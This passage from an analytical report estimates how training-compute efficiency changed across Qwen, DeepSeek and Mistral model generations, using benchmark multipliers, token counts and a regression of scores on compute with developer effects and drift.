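"Comparable" performance is an average of gains and losses. Qwen2.5 models were all trained on the same number of tokens, and Qwen3 models on twice as many, so a Qwen3 model's multiplier on a benchmark is the size of the Qwen2.5 model that would match its score, divided by twice its own size. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B performs like a Qwen2.5 model with about 35 billion parameters, so its multiplier is 35/64, or 0.5x. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B performs like a Qwen2.5 model with 50 billion parameters, a multiplier of 3.1x.

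The next table extends this to earlier generations. Its first two rows use the 7B and 72B models, with a line through the older generation's two models. The last row uses the five Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B.

| Step | Months | HellaSwag | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | BBH | MATH | MMLU, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 to 2 | 4 | 0.8x | 1.4x to 1.5x | 1.4x to 2.1x | 3.3x | 4x to 18x | 2.8x to 3.4x |
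| Qwen2 to 2.5 | 3 | 0.3x to 0.4x | 0.6x to 0.7x | 0.6x to 0.8x | 0.8x to 0.9x | 3x to 14x | 0.1x to 0.2x |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | 7 | – | 0.5x to 0.8x | 1.1x to 7x | 0.7x to 1.5x | 1.0x to 3.5x | 0.3x to 0.6x |

The gains follow almost the same order as the columns. Efficiency fell on HellaSwag in both steps for which Alibaba published scores, while on MATH it rose or stayed the same at every step. This fits Alibaba's description of its training data. The company added code and mathematics for Qwen2. For Qwen2.5, it included the training data of its specialised mathematics and coding models, and cut back on text from shopping sites, social media and entertainment. Qwen3 had a separate training stage of about 5 trillion tokens with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text.

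This pattern could come from a better mix of data, which is a real improvement, or from training on material that resembles the tests. Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2, as it had for earlier models. For Qwen2.5, it removed training text that shared long sequences of words with test questions, but this filter can miss reworded questions.

The highest multipliers are also the least reliable. The 14x figure arises because Qwen2-72B scored only 7 points more on MATH than Qwen2-7B. The line through their scores is therefore nearly flat, and even a small improvement above it converts into a large amount of compute. The MMLU-Pro gain for Qwen3 rises from 1.1x at 1.7B to about 7x at 32B. This could mean that the new recipe works better at larger scale, but it could equally come from the old generation levelling off, since Qwen2.5-72B scored only 3 points more than Qwen2.5-32B.

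Correcting for over-training raises the MMLU multipliers to 2.5–3.7x for the first step, 1.0–1.7x for the second, and 0.9–1.8x for the third. Qwen's drift on MMLU slowed after Qwen2 with or without the correction, though the falling slope near the top of MMLU may exaggerate the slowdown.

### What changes with a mixture of experts

The results above compare dense models, but Qwen3 also includes two mixture-of-experts models, which make the generation look far more efficient. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, so its training took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored about the same as Qwen3-14B, which took 4.7 times as much compute on the same data, and came close to Qwen2.5-32B, which took 5.3 times as much.

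The efficiency gain from one generation to the next can therefore be 1.1x or 5.3x, depending on which Qwen3 model one compares with the old dense model. Neither figure isolates the change in recipe, because Alibaba was already making mixture-of-experts models. Qwen2.5-Turbo, which has 6 billion active parameters, is the fairer comparison. If Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, like the open Qwen2.5 models, it took the same amount of compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

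| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Turbo | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.5 | 81.4 | 1.8x |
| MATH | 55.6 | 59.0 | 2.4x |
| BBH | 76.1 | 81.5 | 2.6x |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.6 | 61.5 | 3.8x |

The slope here comes from Turbo and the larger Qwen2.5-Plus. These multipliers are all above 1, need no extrapolation, and vary much less than those for the dense models. They suggest that Qwen3's recipe was about 2 to 4 times as efficient as Qwen2.5's for a mixture of experts, even though the newer model has fewer parameters in total. Anyone forecasting Alibaba's next large model should give them more weight than the dense results, since the largest Qwen3 model is also a mixture of experts.

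Training compute is harder to count for Qwen2-57B-A14B, a mixture of experts that Alibaba built from the finished Qwen2-7B and trained on another 4.5 trillion tokens. That additional training took 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Including Qwen2-7B's own training raises the total to 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cut the model's multiplier by almost half.

### Qwen3.5 and the missing token count

Qwen3 is the newest generation in the tables because Alibaba did not give a training data total for the next one. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement, *Qwen3.5*, describes the training data only as significantly larger than Qwen3's and as including images as well as text. Later models are already in use, and *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists some from Qwen3.8.

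Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's efficiency gain can still be estimated by assuming a number of training tokens. The model has 17 billion active parameters, compared with 22 billion for Qwen3-235B-A22B, so the two would have used the same training compute if the newer model was trained on 47 trillion tokens. In that case, its compute efficiency would be 1.6 times that of the older model on MMLU, 1.5 times on MATH and 15 times on MMLU-Pro. These estimates convert its score gains into compute using a line through the two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models. If Alibaba doubled the data again, to 72 trillion tokens, the multipliers would fall to about 1x on MMLU and MATH and 10x on MMLU-Pro.

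The uncertainty about tokens changes the answer by only 1.5x over that range, much less than the choice of benchmark does. MATH has also moved from the high end of the results to the low end, so a forecast that mathematics would keep improving fastest would have been wrong. Alibaba's largest gains are now on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The base model's score on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, rose from 43% to 58%.

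### How steady Qwen's drift was

Qwen's releases are so close together that yearly rates calculated from one release to the next are nearly meaningless. The 14 months from Qwen1.5-72B to Qwen3-32B are a better basis. Over that period, Alibaba increased the compute of its largest dense model about fivefold.

| Benchmark | Raw multiplier | Raw, per year | Corrected for over-training | Corrected, per year |
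|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.5x | 0.6x | 1.0x to 2.1x | 1.0x to 1.9x |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.2x | 2.0x | 3.9x to 8.5x | 3.2x to 6.3x |
| BBH | 3.4x | 2.9x | 6x to 13x | 4.7x to 9.1x |
| MATH | 7.8x | 5.8x | 14x to 30x | 9x to 18x |

The corrected ranges reflect only the choice between DeepMind's original constants and the refitted ones. The slopes come from just two Qwen1.5 models, and with a 20% error in the slope, the raw MATH multiplier could be anywhere from 4x to 20x. On MMLU, the same error gives a range of only 0.5x to 0.7x, so the fall in raw efficiency there doesn't depend on the exact slope.

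*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split between mathematics and other skills across open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that the top 2% of post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR, a curve fitted to one period also described models from the next, and the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, the attainable score at a given compute kept rising. Because the models were post-trained, these results include gains that base models don't show. The periods ended in March 2025, just before Qwen3 brought most of Qwen's gain on MMLU-Pro, which may be why they found little movement on that benchmark.

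Qwen's compute efficiency therefore drifted in a consistent direction only on some skills, and the size of the drift varied. Alibaba's recipes kept improving on mathematics through Qwen3, but on MMLU they improved once and then got worse per FLOP as Alibaba trained ever smaller models for longer, so no single yearly rate describes both. For a new dense Qwen model trained on a similar number of tokens per parameter, the dense results support a raw multiplier of around 1x for general performance, ranging from about 0.5x on knowledge to several-fold on reasoning. For a mixture of experts, 2x to 4x per generation is a better starting point, although it rests on a single pair of models.

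## What the DeepSeek and Mistral generations show

DeepSeek and Mistral both began with dense models and later moved to mixtures of experts, and both release weights that anyone can test. DeepSeek also publishes how many tokens its main models trained on, while Mistral generally does not. Outsiders need that number to measure how much a developer's compute efficiency changes between generations. Without it, they can only put limits on the change.

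### DeepSeek's compute from 67B to V4.1

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give the sizes and token counts for the newest models. The release dates from V3 onwards come from a list on DeepSeek's developer site (DeepSeek, 2025).

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | Nov 2023 | 67B | 67B | 2T | 8.0 × 10²³ |
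| V2 | May 2024 | 21B | 236B | 8.1T | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| V3 | Dec 2024 | 37B | 671B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 37B | 671B | at least 14.8T | at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13B | 284B | 32T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49B | 1.6T | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | Sept 2026 | 16B | 552B | 45T | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek made V3.2 by training V3 further without changing its size. Each extra trillion tokens adds about 7% to V3's compute, so the V3.2 figure is a minimum, but it is probably close to the true value.

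When V4.1-Flash reads a prompt, most tokens go through only the first half of its layers, which uses 8 billion active parameters. Generating a token uses both halves, or 16 billion. In training, the model predicts what follows every token, so every token should need both halves, and 16 billion is the right figure for the formula. Using 8 billion would double the multiplier.

The model also handles images, and about one token in eight came from data that includes them. Those tokens probably did little for its scores on text, and excluding them would raise its multipliers by 14%. DeepSeek separately trained the part that processes images, on 47 billion pairs of images and captions. This training used less than 1% of the total compute because the images and the network were both small.

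### Why V2's 42.5% saving is not a multiplier

DeepSeek reported that V2 saved 42.5% of training costs compared with the 67B model. This figure is the saving in chip time for each trillion tokens processed. It doesn't measure how much V2 learned from those tokens, so it does not show a 1.7x (1/0.575) gain in compute efficiency.

The 42.5% saving also understates how much V2 reduced compute. V2 has 21 billion active parameters instead of 67 billion, so it needs 69% fewer operations for each token. If each operation had taken as much GPU time as before, the saving would have been 69%. Instead, each operation took about 1.8 times as much, or 1.5 times after including V2's attention. One likely reason is that a mixture of experts spreads its experts over many chips, which spend time sending tokens to each other.

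DeepSeek also trained V2 on four times as many tokens as the 67B model. Chip time per token fell by 42.5%, but chip time for the whole run rose by 133% and compute, measured in FLOP, rose by 27%. Only the increase in compute belongs in the multiplier, together with the gain in score.

With V3, DeepSeek instead reduced the chip time each operation took, using 8-bit arithmetic and a schedule, DualPipe, in which chips calculate and communicate at the same time. Dividing 6ND by chip-hours gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour for V3, the same as for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. The figure for Llama 4 Maverick, which is a mixture of experts like V3, is about a quarter lower. DeepSeek's engineers therefore seem to have removed most of the usual loss of efficiency from spreading experts over many chips. V3 was cheaper to train than the 405B model because it used less than a tenth of the compute.

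### Which changes raise capability per FLOP

The distinction between cheaper operations and more productive ones runs through all of DeepSeek's recipe changes.

| Change | Capability per FLOP | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained mixture of experts (V2 onwards) | Higher | Each FLOP tends to cost more |
| New load balancing and multi-token prediction (V3) | Higher | Little direct effect on training |
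| Muon optimiser and wider connections between layers (V4) | Higher | Some extra work per training step |
| Better data (every generation) | Higher | None |
| Compressed attention (V2 onwards) | About the same | Less memory when generating text |
| Sparse attention (V3.2 onwards) | Higher on long texts, but the 6ND formula doesn't count it | Fewer operations on long texts |
| 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe (V3) | About the same | Each FLOP is faster |

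In a fine-grained mixture of experts, a small network called a router scores many small experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. V4-Flash has 256 of these experts in most layers and uses six at a time, plus one that processes every token. There are about 370 billion ways to choose six experts out of 256. If the experts were three times the size, the same amount of computation would use two out of 85, with only 3,570 possible combinations. Using smaller experts lets each one specialise more narrowly without adding computation.

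Routers tend to overuse some experts. The standard remedy is an extra penalty during training, which evens out the load but can make the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 mostly avoids the penalty by raising or lowering each expert's score based on how heavily it has been used. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead and found that this improved its benchmark scores.

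Compressed attention is a different kind of change because it does almost nothing for the multiplier. A model stores information about earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to process them again. DeepSeek's method makes that cache much smaller while performing about as well as ordinary attention, which is valuable to a company serving millions of users.

Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, is harder to classify because it removes operations that the 6ND formula doesn't count. For V3, attention operations came to about 13% of the 6ND total on texts of 4,096 tokens. That share grows in proportion to the length of the text, so at 64,000 tokens, the length at which DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from the start, V3's attention would have needed about twice as many operations as the 6ND total. An outsider who uses 6ND for both generations will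 miss this improvement, which matters little for short benchmark questions but a great deal for working through long documents.

DeepSeek's own comparisons of operations also need care, because they weight operations by precision. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP that V3.2 needs to generate a token, but it measures this in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs". A similar comparison in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. These weights are sensible for comparing costs, but in a multiplier they would make a switch to lower precision look like a better recipe.

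### Multipliers from V3.2 to V4.1

For the first two steps, a gain in score counts as efficiency only if it is larger than the extra compute would produce by itself. V2 used 1.3 times as much compute as the 67B model. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, that would add about 2 points to a score of 55%, so any larger gain means a multiplier above 1. V3 used 3.2 times as much compute as V2, so its gain would have to exceed about 9 points.

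The 2026 generations allow a direct measurement because DeepSeek tested each new base model and the previous generation under the same conditions. V4 comes in two sizes with almost the same recipe, so comparing them shows how performance changes with compute. V3.2 has only one size, so it is easiest to reverse the usual method and estimate how much compute the V4 recipe would need to match V3.2.

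On MMLU-Pro, the log-odds after correcting for guessing are 0.48 for V3.2, 0.61 for V4-Flash and 0.87 for V4-Pro. The line through the two V4 models rises by 0.45 for each tenfold increase in compute and reaches V3.2's score at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3.2 used at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the multiplier is 2.6x. V4.1-Flash can be compared with the same line in the usual way.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | V3.2 to V4 | V4 to V4.1 | Both steps |
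|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 | 3.9x | 3.9x | 15x |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 | 2.6x | 2.7x | 6.9x |
| SuperGPQA (graduate knowledge) | 45.0 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 | 1.7x | 1.9x | 3.4x |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 | 1.5x | 1.1x | 1.7x |
| HellaSwag | 86.4 | 85.7 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 0.9x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
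| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 | 0.7x | 1.2x | 0.9x |

The two steps look very similar on the first three tests, which would help a forecaster, but both multipliers depend on the same line through the same two V4 models. With the steeper slope from Mertens and colleagues, the first step on MMLU-Pro is 1.9x if V4-Flash represents the new generation and 1.1x if V4-Pro does. The second step is 1.4x measured from V4-Flash and 2.5x measured from V4-Pro.

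HumanEval gives the largest gains and is the least reliable test in the table. It has only 164 problems, so chance alone can easily move a score by 3 or 4 points, which changes a multiplier by almost 2x. BigCodeBench, another programming test, shows a loss for the first step. V4-Pro scored 59.2% on it, compared with 63.9% for V3.2. Because V4-Pro scored lower with about three times as much compute, its multiplier on this test is below about 0.34x, even without estimating a slope.

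Some comparisons that don't use slopes are more encouraging. V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks with about a quarter less compute, so its multiplier is above 1.3x on each of those. DeepSeek also measured how well its base models predict text from internal documents, private code and academic material. This is close to measuring loss, and it is much harder to practise for than a public test. V4.1-Flash did better than V4-Pro on all of these collections with less than half the compute, so its multiplier is more than 2.2x. The main reservation is that DeepSeek chose the texts from its own daily work and had added more recent code to V4.1's training data.

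DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. Part of this comes from longer training, as with Qwen3's claim to match models twice its size. V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, so the saving in training compute is 2.2x.

Total size also affects these results, as it did for Llama 4. V3.2 has 18 total parameters for every active one, V4-Flash has 22, V4-Pro has 33, and V4.1-Flash has 35. V4-Pro has by far the most total parameters, which may be why it is so far ahead on SimpleQA Verified. V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many total parameters as V4-Flash. DeepSeek attributes much of V4.1's improvement to better training data, which is plausible, but the published scores can't separate the effect of the data from that of the extra parameters.

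Correcting for over-training would raise the multipliers a lot. The Chinchilla formula gives a penalty of 2.3x for V3, about 3x for V4-Pro and roughly 7x for both Flash models. With these corrections, the two steps on MMLU-Pro become 12x and 7x. These figures deserve little weight because the formula ignores V4-Flash's 271 billion inactive parameters.

Missing compute is less of a worry for DeepSeek than for Llama 4 or Qwen3. DeepSeek used distillation after pre-training, so distillation doesn't affect the base models' scores. For V4.1, DeepSeek also filtered out model-generated text that added little new information.

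The choice of start date matters more. V3.2 came out less than five months before V4, so the 2.6x on MMLU-Pro is equivalent to 11x a year. But V3.2's base is essentially V3's, from December 2024, and counting from then gives 16 months and 2.1x a year. Over both steps, from V3 to V4.1-Flash, the yearly rates are about 3.1x on MMLU-Pro, 2.0x on SuperGPQA, 1.4x on SimpleQA Verified and 0.9x on MATH. The order is similar in the Qwen3.5 estimates, where efficiency also improved much more on MMLU-Pro than on MATH.

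### Mistral's missing token counts

Mistral released its first two open models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, in late 2023 without disclosing token counts or GPU-hours. It didn't disclose them for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, either. Mistral also didn't publish the size of the first Mistral Large, so that model can't be placed on a compute scale at all.

Mistral disclosed a little more about its newer flagships. It says Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion and was trained from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It says Large 4, released in preview in October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion and was trained from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips. Training from scratch rules out a reused checkpoint, but the chip counts can't be converted to chip-hours because Mistral doesn't say in the announcements how long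 the training took. In the model card that Nvidia hosts for Large 3, every field about the training data reads "Undisclosed".

One can still set limits by assuming Mistral used about as many tokens as other developers did at the time. The ranges below are assumptions based on models such as Llama 2, Qwen2, DeepSeek-V3 and V4.1-Flash.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Assumed tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Uncertainty in the multiplier from the previous row |
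|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Sept 2023 | 7B | 2T to 8T | 0.8 to 3.4 × 10²³ | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | 13B | 2T to 8T | 1.6 to 6.2 × 10²³ | 16-fold |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123B | 5T to 15T | 3.7 to 11 × 10²⁴ | 12-fold |
| Large 3 | Dec 2025 | 41B | 15T to 36T | 3.7 to 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 7-fold |
| Large 4 | Oct 2026 | 49B | 15T to 45T | 4.4 to 13 × 10²⁴ | 7-fold |

The last column is the ratio of the highest multiplier the compute figures allow to the lowest. It doesn't include uncertainty about scores. Fourfold uncertainties about the compute of Mistral 7B and Mixtral combine into a sixteenfold one if the errors are independent, but they may not be. If Mistral used the same data for both models, the ratio of their compute is the ratio of their active parameters, 7 to 13, and the uncertainty about it disappears. Assuming the same data would be reasonable as a central guess for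 two models released three months apart, but not for Large 2 and Large 3.

The chip counts narrow the last range slightly. If each of the two newest models trained for 30 to 120 days at 25% to 40% of its chips' peak 16-bit speed, Large 3 took 1.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Large 4 took 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The range for Large 3 is wider than the estimate from tokens, so it adds nothing. The range for Large 4 starts higher than the estimate from tokens, so the combined range is 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵. The ratio of Large 3's compute to Large 4's is then between 0.28 and 1.4, and the uncertainty in the multiplier falls from sevenfold to fivefold.

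To see the effect on drift, suppose Large 3's recipe would have needed four times its compute to match Large 4's base model. The multiplier would then be between 1.1x and 5.8x, which over the ten months between the releases is 1.1x to 8x a year. That range covers almost everything from a developer that is barely improving to one of the fastest in the field. Knowing both token counts would reduce it to a single figure.

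The fourfold gain is also an invented figure, because Mistral's announcements of Large 4 focus on the finished model rather than its base. Scores for finished models are a poor substitute because later training can raise them too. Mistral reports that Large 4 rose from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, between the preview and the release of the weights later in October. In between, the company added three weeks of reinforcement learning but did not pre-train a new generation. If tenfold compute adds 1.0 to the log-odds on that test, the improvement looks like a 3.8x gain in pre-training efficiency. Mistral reported the preview score itself, so a difference in testing may explain some of the improvement.

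Even the order of generations is unclear. ChangeRadar's *Mistral* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the company's models, lists Medium 3.5, not Large 3, as the replacement for Large 2.1. Someone measuring drift between flagships would compare Large 2.1 with Large 3, while a customer following Mistral's advice would move to Medium 3.5, which differs in size from Large 3.

### What continuous disclosure makes possible

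DeepSeek has similar complications. It now sends requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready, so a small model has temporarily replaced a large one (DeepSeek, 2026). In October, five weeks after releasing V4.1-Flash, the company released an update with better benchmark scores and shorter outputs (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026). These changes do little to distort an estimate of drift, because the base models have published scores and known compute, and an outsider can choose which two to compare.

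A continuous record also exposes changes in testing. V4-Flash scored 82.6% on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, in the V4 report and 83.9% in the V4.1 report. The base model hadn't changed, but DeepSeek had started giving it worked examples before each question. Someone who compared V3.2's score from the first report with V4.1-Flash's from the second would have mistaken a 1.3-point gain from prompting for an improvement in the recipe.

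The remaining uncertainty about DeepSeek comes mostly from the benchmarks, the slope and the effect of total size. More testing could reduce some of it, since the weights are public. The same tests would help with Mistral wherever it releases a base model, but no test of a finished model will reveal how many tokens it trained on. An outsider can say with some confidence that, since V3, DeepSeek's compute efficiency has risen about 2x to 3x a year on broad tests of knowledge and hardly at all on MATH. The public figures for Mistral are not enough to tell whether efficiency rose between Large 3 and Large 4.

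## Separating drift from a developer's standing advantage and from noise

DeepSeek's gain of 2x to 3x a year on knowledge tests may be a trend, or it may reflect one ordinary release followed by two lucky ones. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of the model scatter, and the study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues has the most detailed one.

### The regression behind the multipliers

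The study uses an ordinary least-squares regression:

Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Y is the log-odds of a model's MMLU-Pro score after correcting for guessing, and C is its training compute, calculated as 6ND. The period effect has one value, shared by all developers, for each of three periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The developer effect is a constant for each of ten main developers, measured relative to a group of small developers. The model effect is the part of Y left over after the other terms are accounted for.

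Each effect converts into a multiplier just as a difference in height between two lines does. Multiplying compute by M adds β × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds, and setting that equal to the effect gives

M = 10^(effect / β)

The estimated slope β is 0.789 and the effect of the last period is 0.692, so shared progress since the first period is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5x. The effect of the middle period is 0.702, so the whole estimated gain comes between the first and second periods. But progress probably didn't stop in mid-2024. Even with hundreds of models in the data, the standard errors are 0.18 and 0.13, large enough to hide a sizeable later gain.

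Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each influence explains. Each share depends on the order in which they add the influences to the regression, so they averaged over all the orders (a Shapley decomposition). Compute explains 32% of the variation, developers 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from main developers, compute explains 45% and the model-specific part is still 36%.

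### How firm the standing advantages are

The table converts the published developer effects into multipliers. The intervals treat the slope used in the conversion as exact.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Efficiency relative to small developers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 4.8x | 1.0x to 23x |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6.2x | 2x to 19x |
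| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7.0x | 2x to 22x |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 8.7x | 0.2x to 380x |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23x | 9x to 57x |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5x | 37x to 99x |
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61x | 41x to 92x |

The intervals for the three closed developers are too wide to be of much use. Their models are much larger than those of small developers, and this gap in size multiplies any error in the slope. The narrow intervals for Microsoft and Nvidia understate the uncertainty. The researchers clustered the standard errors by developer, and since each developer's model effects average zero by construction, this method ignores the scatter among a developer's own models. If Nvidia had five models in the data and each was typically off by a factor of 4, its average alone would be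 uncertain by almost a factor of 2. The missing compute for Minitron's parent model is another reason to doubt Nvidia's figure.

The ranking also depends on which models are compared. Over the whole sample, Meta appears about twice as efficient as DeepSeek. In a separate regression on the larger half of the main developers' models, DeepSeek appears 7 times as efficient as Meta. The slope in that regression is only 0.467, so a given difference in score also converts into a larger difference in compute. A developer effect is an average over a particular set of models and may not describe the flagship a forecaster cares about.

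Compute efficiency varies about as much between models from the same developer as it does between developers. Repeating the analysis with the hardest MATH problems widened the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles from 41x to 186x and raised the estimate of shared progress from 7.5x to 11x.

### Scale at the frontier, and two doubtful compute figures

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They attribute to compute 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. A starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny training run, reproduces both.

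The gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is easier to interpret. It is 2.5 in log-odds, with +2.9 from compute, +0.7 from shared progress, +0.3 from the change of developer and −1.3 from the models themselves (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The last figure is odd because it implies that GPT-4.5 was 44 times less efficient relative to OpenAI's average than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

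A more likely explanation is that GPT-4.5's compute figure is much too high. The study's dataset lists it as 10^27.6, or 4 × 10²⁷, FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, that comes to between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 H100s running for 165 days at full 16-bit speed would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

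With the hardware-based range and the rest of the regression unchanged, compute explains roughly 70 to 90% of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compared with more than 100% under the published figures. Compute's share of GPT-4.5's performance falls from 88% to between 74% and 80%, about the same as for Llama 2. Compute is still the largest factor, but the regression no longer shows that its importance has grown.

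The high figure comes from LifeArchitect.ai, the website that supplied estimates for 16 models. Alan Thompson (2026), who writes the site, explains that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means a range of roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion on a more cautious view. Some of his estimates have proved accurate. He put Grok-3 at about 3 trillion parameters months before the head of xAI confirmed that number. But he estimates training tokens from the parameter estimate and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, so a twofold error in parameters can become a fourfold error in compute. He also uses benchmark scores, reasoning that a jump in scores has usually meant a jump in size and compute. If compute figures come partly from scores, a regression of scores on compute will overstate how closely the two are related.

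When the researchers left out those 16 models, they still found that scale was the main cause of frontier progress. The best remaining late model was DeepSeek-V3, listed at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure matches 6ND with V3's total parameters instead of its active ones. The correct figure is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, four times Llama 2 70B's compute. At the study's slope, that increase explains about 0.5 of the 1.8 gain in log-odds, or about a quarter, while the higher figure would explain four-fifths. The V3 score is also about 10 percentage points above the one DeepSeek reports for the V3.2 base model, so part of the remaining gain probably comes from post-training. If the dataset treats DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models the same way, the developer effect of 2.3x is also too low.

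### What one constant per developer leaves out

None of these corrections would reveal drift. Each developer has a single constant, so any drift ends up in the model effects. Mertens and colleagues say they had too few observations to let the developer effects change over time.

A better model could remove any hidden drift, but that would leave most of the 41x gap. Even if every main developer had gained or lost ground on the field at 3x a year for two years, that drift would account for only about a fifth of the variance in the model effects. Removing it would reduce the typical scatter from a factor of 4.3 to a factor of 3.7.

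Much of the scatter may come from fine-tuning. Of the 809 entries, 770 derive from 211 base models, and a fine-tuned entry usually has its base model's token count. Two versions of one base model can therefore have almost the same recorded compute but quite different scores.

The sample also ends in March 2025, before most of the changes of the past two years. It excludes 10 reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the researchers had no data on how much compute their reasoning uses. Adding them back left the overall decomposition unchanged but made frontier progress depend less on scale. So if a developer's efficiency rose mainly through reinforcement learning, this data would show little of that increase.

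### A regression with a trend for each developer

To measure drift directly, one can add a term that lets each developer's efficiency change steadily:

Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + τ × (t − t₀) + model effect

Here t is the release date in years, t₀ is the midpoint of the developer's releases, and τ has a separate value for each developer. Each of the three explanations for a surprising score now has its own term: the developer effect is the standing advantage at the midpoint, τ is the drift, and the model effect is the scatter. Since the period effects contain the progress that all developers share, 10^(τ/β) is the developer's yearly drift relative to the field. One developer or group must be the reference, with its trend set to zero. Without the period effects, 10^(τ/β) is the developer's whole yearly drift.

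For a single developer with a known slope, the regression reduces to a straight line through a few points. Each generation's efficiency in factors of ten is Y/β − log₁₀(C), and d is the amount by which it rises each year:

efficiency = starting level + d × t + scatter

A drift of 3x a year is a d of 0.477, and no drift is a d of zero.

The slope of score against compute has to come from data outside the developer's own line of models. A developer's compute usually grows with each generation, so we can't tell from its flagships alone whether a higher score came from more compute or from a later recipe. Suppose a developer's compute rises tenfold over two years and its efficiency rises 3x a year. With the slope of 0.789, the calculation recovers the 3x. A slope one standard error lower (0.597) gives 6.2x a year, and a slope one standard error higher (0.981) gives 1.9x. Adding more generations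 doesn't reduce this error.

The slope may also change over time. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change, but their estimates rise from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. The 95% interval for that rise runs from −0.22 to 0.54, so they could easily have missed a change big enough to distort an estimate of drift.

### What four generations can reveal

Even with a perfectly known slope, the scatter limits what a short series can show. The usual formula, which R Documentation's *Power of a t-Test for Linear Trend* sets out, is

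standard error of d = σ / √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average)

σ is the standard deviation of the scatter. The 41x gap is 1.61 factors of ten, because log₁₀(41) = 1.61. In a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 2.56 standard deviations above the 10th, so σ is 1.61/2.56, or 0.63. That is the factor of 4.3 used above.

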